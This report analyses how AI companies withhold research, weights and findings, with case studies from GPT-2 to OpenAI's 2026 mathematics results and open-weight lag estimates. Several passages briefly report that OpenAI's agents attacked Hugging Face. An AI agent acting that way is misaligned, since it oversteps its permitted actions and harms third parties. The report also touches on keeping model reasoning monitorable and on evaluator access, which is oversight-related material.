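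ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind said it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The change followed DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. Teams working on Google's commercial Gemini models now had more resources than teams doing research, so a scientist who preferred to write papers could lose computing power as well as time.

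Counts of papers are a poor way to measure such a change. Sifted reports an estimate by the search company Zeta Alpha that DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, a year before the merger. That figure measures how much other researchers used what DeepMind released, not how much it kept back, and one year's share cannot show a trend. Even a series of such figures would be hard to interpret, because a laboratory could withhold its three most valuable methods and still publish almost as many papers as before. Its share of the most-cited papers might eventually fall, but it would also fall if other laboratories improved.

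### Meta's review and DeepSeek's reports

Meta had been more open than most of its American competitors because it let people download the weights of its Llama models, though it did not disclose their training data. In the autumn of 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the company's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) would have to submit its papers to additional review. According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta wanted the scientists to spend more energy on products and less on publishing, since other companies could also benefit from the results. A spokesperson denied that Meta had prevented anyone from publishing. That may be true, but a review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without formally blocking any.

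In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its design and code private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already given a safety reason for more caution, writing in a statement quoted on Hacker News that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns". Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* explains two of the usual concerns about open release, that people can remove a model's safeguards and that its maker can hardly tell who is misusing it.

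Zuckerberg spoke publicly about safety, while employees told journalists about competition. Gieryn's work on how scientists describe science to different audiences would lead us to expect this difference. Both reasons may be genuine, but the danger of releasing weights does not explain why ordinary papers from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, needed more review.

Some companies publish details of their models despite competition. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on its V3 model that gave the model's size, design, training method and computing time. Anyone could download the weights, but DeepSeek did not release the training data. A company less well known than OpenAI may gain more from having outside developers adopt its models than it loses by helping competitors. Because the company decides what to publish, its reports, like those of drug companies, are weak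 evidence of what its scientists value.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish important findings while withholding the models that produced them. In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On 8 September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Later that month it claimed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it did not name the problems.

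Mathematicians could not check a claim like that. OpenAI asked several of them to help set up an external advisory board, but they instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions. They asked other mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies.

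In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice was that any companies continuing to do so should publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

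OpenAI followed part of this advice. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company also provided ten summaries of the model's reasoning and versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems but disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name. Some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

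The table compares this release with those of GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek V3 (2024) | OpenAI's mathematics model (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Test results | Test results | 722 manuscripts |
| Methods | Withheld | Described in detail | Mostly withheld |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Code | Withheld | Code for running the model | Proofs in Lean, but not the model's code |
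| Weights | Withheld | Released | Withheld |
| Access | Available to customers | Available to anyone | Withheld |

Outsiders could not use this model, and they knew less about it than they had about GPT-4, although OpenAI would have seemed extraordinarily open that October to anyone who judged openness by counting papers.

Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London later that month worried about access to models as well as publication. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised $5 million to a fund that would let some researchers use their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in her native Romania could apply. Martin Hairer, also a member of AGMAI, said that freely available models were no substitute because they could not compete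 with the best ones. If he is right, mathematicians without access to the best models may be unable to compete for new results even if OpenAI publishes all of its own.

### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third addressed part of another Millennium Prize problem. It was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists and let them decide when to publish it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

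OpenAI attributed the delay to the proof's length and complexity, not to competition or danger. In the announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company said that its model had produced the proof on 9 September and that it had then waited for a version in Lean, which it finished on 16 October. AGMAI replied that the finished Lean version left no scientific reason for further delay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式*. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to OpenAI's choosing which experts could see the proof. Other researchers approved of consulting experts but wanted everyone to have the material at the same time.

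On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that it had published the Lean version, about a million lines of code, but not the written proof. It released everything else on 25 November, 77 days after the model produced the proof and 40 days after OpenAI finished checking it in Lean.

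In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended the committee's caution. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people have to decide whether it proves what its author claims. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it relied on. They thought these problems justified a short, fixed delay in such cases.

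*The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that OpenAI had already advertised its result, so the secrecy protected its claims from challenge for a month. This seems right. Scientists have often kept a result to themselves until they had checked it, which Mitroff considered a respectable counter-norm, but they did not usually announce it to the press first. OpenAI's method was closer to the seventeenth-century practice of publishing a discovery as an anagram to claim priority without revealing it. Levent Alpoge and Ethan Sussman were working on the same problem and posting their work publicly, so an early announcement might have helped OpenAI secure priority.

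The checking did not have to be done in private, either. Mathematicians could read the Navier–Stokes solution from the day OpenAI released it. Within a month, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown that the Lean version did not match the written paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Public criticism had exposed much the same kind of problem that the Yang–Mills committee looked for in private.

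The committee also gave way on the principle. Its members wrote that physicists should decide in an open discussion whether to delay such results, and that the committee would not delay any more until then. They were eminent scientists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and they changed their policy after what they called "a good deal of controversy". This is better evidence of an enforced norm than a survey answer, because colleagues disapproved of the secrecy and the committee responded.

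OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also appealed to the norm. On a podcast quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, he said humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and the company should not be "sitting on" a major discovery. Asked whether it had unpublished breakthroughs, he answered, "We do. Of course." The two statements are compatible if OpenAI withholds its discoveries only briefly, but outsiders cannot check how long it has had them.

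### Where safety and commerce conflict

Some mathematics could be dangerous to publish. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told Infobae's source that private companies should not own fundamental knowledge, but he accepted secrecy for a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that laboratories already have major results in cryptography, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*. No laboratory has confirmed this. If one did have such a result, safety would be a good reason to withhold it, and the public would probably never learn of the decision.

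OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is easier to assess. The company released the model to customers but limited its strongest cyberattack and defence features to a small group of testers. The restriction covered the dangerous part of the product and cost the company some sales, so concern about danger explains it better than competition does. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prevent a serious attack by a customer.

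In both cases, a company can have safety and commercial reasons for the same secrecy. These reasons are more likely to conflict when the company lets outsiders inspect its models, because inspectors may need information that the company wants to keep from competitors. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

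A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI set on sharing information in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, nearly the same access as its own employees. But it told employees not to share its model designs, which it considered especially likely to leak. OpenAI ran a similar pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

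There may be a safety argument for protecting designs even from inspectors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that attention to a new technique could start a race to build models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor. A leak to competitors might start such a race. But inspectors can hardly judge whether people can still monitor a model without knowing how it works. A company whose main concern was safety would probably look for a secure way to tell them, as the influenza board wanted to do with health officials. The companies were willing to share almost everything except designs, which suggests that they chose what to withhold based on its commercial value.

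### What the researchers did

Most researchers seem to have stayed when their employers restricted publishing, but few have explained why. Some left DeepMind, in some cases directly because of the new rules, according to ITdaily. One former scientist told the Financial Times that the company had begun to care more about products and less about "research for the public good". The reporting does not show how many left or what salaries they gave up, and people who leave a famous laboratory can usually find another good job.

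Yann LeCun, then Meta's most prominent AI scientist, considered stepping down in September 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes this partly to Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. LeCun also rejected the kind of model that Meta was concentrating on. He left at the end of the year to found his own company. Meta's new publication rules may have contributed to his decision, but he had enough other reasons that he might have left anyway.

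Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers at OpenAI, tried to negotiate an exception under which companies would keep building models that write out their reasoning, so that people could monitor it. In 2025, before Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI, all three worked on a paper about this with leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Competitors could evidently still publish together on safety, as OpenAI's charter had anticipated.

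In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt. Korbak complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

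OpenAI fired all three researchers that autumn. It said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this and deny giving confidential information to anyone outside. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. By their own account, the researchers believed they were following the rules, so we cannot say they knowingly gave up their jobs for openness. They also wanted to tell a few trusted inspectors about a danger, a much narrower aim than giving knowledge to everyone. But Korbak said colleagues had since become afraid to talk to outside organizations, so the firings have probably made even this narrow disclosure seem riskier.

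### Pay, departures and silence

Researchers may have accepted secrecy because their employers paid them more. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages, including shares, that reputedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. If scientists want compensation for giving up publication, pay should rise as secrecy spreads. But it would also rise if companies were simply competing for a few people with rare skills.

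Suppose a researcher earned $1 million a year at a laboratory that let her publish, and now earns $3 million at the same laboratory, which has since banned publishing. If a laboratory that still allows publishing would pay her $2.7 million today, only $300,000 of her $2 million raise compensates her for the ban. To measure this compensation, economists would need to compare offers made to the same person at the same time, as Stern did with biologists.

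Departures can also make a laboratory's researchers seem to have become more content. For example, 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers might object to a new publication rule. If 30 of them leave and the company replaces them with people who don't mind the rule, only 10 objectors remain, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider comparing the laboratory before and after might wrongly conclude that its scientists had stopped believing in openness when their pay went up.

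Employees who stay may object privately. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) described growing frustration at DeepMind in London over legal limits on what employees could say. As a condition of employment, many had signed a clause that barred them from disparaging the company. Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some openly criticized it. It is doubtful whether Google could enforce the clause or would try to, but one employee told the Post that its purpose was to intimidate people whether or not it was enforced.

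## What machine-learning researchers say about withholding

Many machine-learning researchers have given their opinions on withholding in essays, petitions and a large survey. Much of the early argument was about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the full dataset, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*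 (2019), lists the dangers the company feared: fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abuse on social media.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to generate hype, an accusation a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). In 2016 the intern had searched a similar model's output for a single plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. GPT-2 was evidently a real advance, but that doesn't settle OpenAI's motive, because a company can be sincerely worried and still enjoy the publicity.

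EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Most outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim without the model. OpenAI gave some partners full access, but it chose them itself, so other researchers had to rely on those partners' findings.

The online magazine The Gradient published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) also made a case for release. Its author did not claim to know the right answer, but thought the case for release had received too little thoughtful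 attention.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Some other developers followed its example. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar system. Nobody had ordered these developers to withhold their models, so at least some researchers thought withholding was respectable when they believed a model was dangerous.

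*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's partners had found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. The fears might have been exaggerated, or the delay might have worked, but misuse could also have gone unnoticed if the text was so hard to detect.

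Other developers released larger models from August onwards, but OpenAI still waited until November, explaining that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. This delay can hardly have protected anyone, so it is better evidence that OpenAI wanted to establish a norm of caution than that it still feared GPT-2. Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights in 2022, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

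### A survey of conference authors

In September and October 2019, while the full GPT-2 was still private, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the results. The survey asked researchers what they thought about publication, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of it.

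Zhang and colleagues asked whether machine-learning institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to affect real decisions, such as whether to publish parts of the research. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed and 33 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed did not necessarily favour secrecy, since they could expect most reviews to end in full publication.

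In another question, respondents rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each rated three of seven parts on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"), with 3 meaning that researchers "are encouraged to share". The table gives the average ratings.

| Part of the research | All respondents | Academics | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
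| General description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Eighty-four per cent said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had withheld the trained model of GPT-2, the item that the fewest respondents thought researchers must always share. Its later refusal to describe how it trained GPT-4 went much further against these opinions.

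Academics and industry researchers gave almost the same ratings to results and descriptions of methods, which bring their authors credit. Industry researchers gave lower ratings than academics to trained models and training data, which are expensive to produce and useful to competitors. This pattern fits the interest reading, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. Only 42 industry researchers rated the trained model, some respondents worked in both sectors, and Zhang and colleagues reported no significant difference between the groups. Where respondents earned their first degrees may have mattered more. Those with first degrees from Asia gave the trained model an average rating of 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those with first degrees from North America.

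Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. But their ratings of how openly to share were about the same as everyone else's. Concern about danger seems to have made them want to discuss risky publications without making them less attached to openness in general.

Thirty-one per cent of the survey respondents who were asked said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The survey had no similar question about what they would sacrifice for openness. Asking how they would respond to a ban on publishing would have tested their commitment to openness better than the ratings do, even if some people exaggerated.

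Academics were also more likely to respond, making up 80 per cent of respondents but 68 per cent of a sample of non-respondents. Most importantly, the public argument in 2019 was about GPT-2, a model that could write a plausible news story. A researcher who wanted everyone to have GPT-2 might feel differently about a model that can break into computers.

### The AlphaFold 3 protest

In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they combine with other molecules. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it offered only a web server on which scientists could run predictions.

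The biologist Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that researchers were exchanging a flurry of emails within an hour. "We can't reproduce them," she said of DeepMind's claims. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues complained that they had neither the code nor a version of the program they could run themselves, so they could not test it or use it on a large scale. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed DeepMind's paper for the journal. The letter said he had not received the code "despite repeated requests" (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter.

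DeepMind had said that the server struck a balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. Its London spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity and ethical concerns as the reason for publishing without the code. But Undark points out that DeepMind had never explicitly said it limited access for biosecurity reasons. Skipper may have found an exception for safety easier to defend than one for profit.

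DeepMind soon gave way and promised an open version within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. According to a *Nature* report republished by Human Progress, only academic scientists could get the weights, and only on request. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that approval took two or three days.

Like the geneticists who fought DuPont over the Oncomouse, the protesters made a powerful company change its policy, but they also needed its product for their own research. They objected to DeepMind's claiming credit in a leading journal without letting colleagues check the work. That objection was not hypocritical, even though structural biologists rarely circulate their own findings before publication, as Hill and Stein found. Undark's writer suggested that DeepMind could have posted a preprint or a blog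 post until it was ready to release the rest. The company could then have kept its code private, but without the prestige of a *Nature* paper.

The compromise suited university scientists much better than those at drug companies. Other researchers have since built OpenFold3, an open alternative. Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, works for a drug company, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. DeepMind's secrecy therefore delayed its competitors but did not stop them from trying to build the same thing.

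### How much time withholding buys

We can partly test the atomic scientists' no-secret argument for AI by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best private ones.

Epoch AI, a research organization, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

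In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of models including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The table compares these estimates with others, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

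| Who measured | What | Open-weight models released or compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (October 2026 estimate) | 6 to 7 months |

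Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag in hacking has grown. Epoch AI also warns that its general estimates may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months before selling it, its lead is longer than estimated here.

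A lag of a few months between the best private models and downloadable ones can support either side of the argument. Those who favour open weights can say that withholding deprives thousands of researchers of a useful model and only briefly delays misuse. AISI instead calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best private models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

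The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose a private model helps a software company find and fix a flaw in a program that hospitals use, and attackers can download an equally capable model four months later. A hospital that installs the fix within three months is safe from this attack, but one that takes a year is exposed for eight months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the campaign group SaferAI, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

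Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Software developers who publish their fixes openly may therefore have less time to protect users than the gap between publication and delivery implies.

AISI emphasizes that release is also irreversible. A company that withholds a harmless model can release it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason for caution about the most dangerous models, though it would justify withholding almost anything if we ignored what other researchers lose by waiting.

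The lag also depends on how much the leading companies have already disclosed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. It considers whether such companies can keep up by hiring talented people and through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). They can also build on published methods, including the transformer and the techniques in DeepSeek's reports.

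A four-month lag therefore does not show how long competitors would have taken if the leaders had published nothing and sold no access. The no-secret argument had the same weakness after the Soviet test of 1949, because spies had supplied many of the details. If shared methods keep the lag short, companies could lengthen it by publishing less. But if distillation matters more, withholding papers would gain them little time as long as anyone could buy their models' answers. The published estimates do not separate these effects.

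In August 2026 even Z.ai, a company known for open weights, gave only selected security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model had scored higher than the leading American models on one test of finding known security flaws. By October Epoch AI was calling GLM-5.3 the top open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction was probably temporary. Z.ai may have been worried about misuse, but calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, as GPT-2's critics had noticed.

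### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and also names OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

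Employees of the biggest AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted a way to slow down if it became necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the statement sound more drastic than it was.

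Pacing differs from secrecy. Like the biologists who postponed experiments in 1974, the signatories were concerned with what people should create, so a researcher could support the statement and still want to publish everything she found. In its endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI even said it hoped to work with "the open-source community" on the tools.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach may have persuaded some people to sign the statement, but we cannot tell how many, because nobody had asked the same people before it happened. The statement also doesn't show what most employees thought, because those who disagreed could simply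 not sign.

Signing also required little sacrifice. Employees were hardly defying their employers when senior executives had signed too. A coordinated slowdown would also restrain competitors, as the influenza researchers' pause did, and it might suit companies already ahead.

Earlier that month, other technology companies had published a letter defending open weights. Willison quotes its appeal to "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, the company said it had never advocated banning open weights, but it warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading and would also protect Anthropic's lead. This looks like boundary-work, since each side described openness in a way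 that suited its business.

The statement would be better evidence that danger had changed researchers' views on openness if it had asked them to withhold their own methods, even though a rival might then publish first and take the credit.
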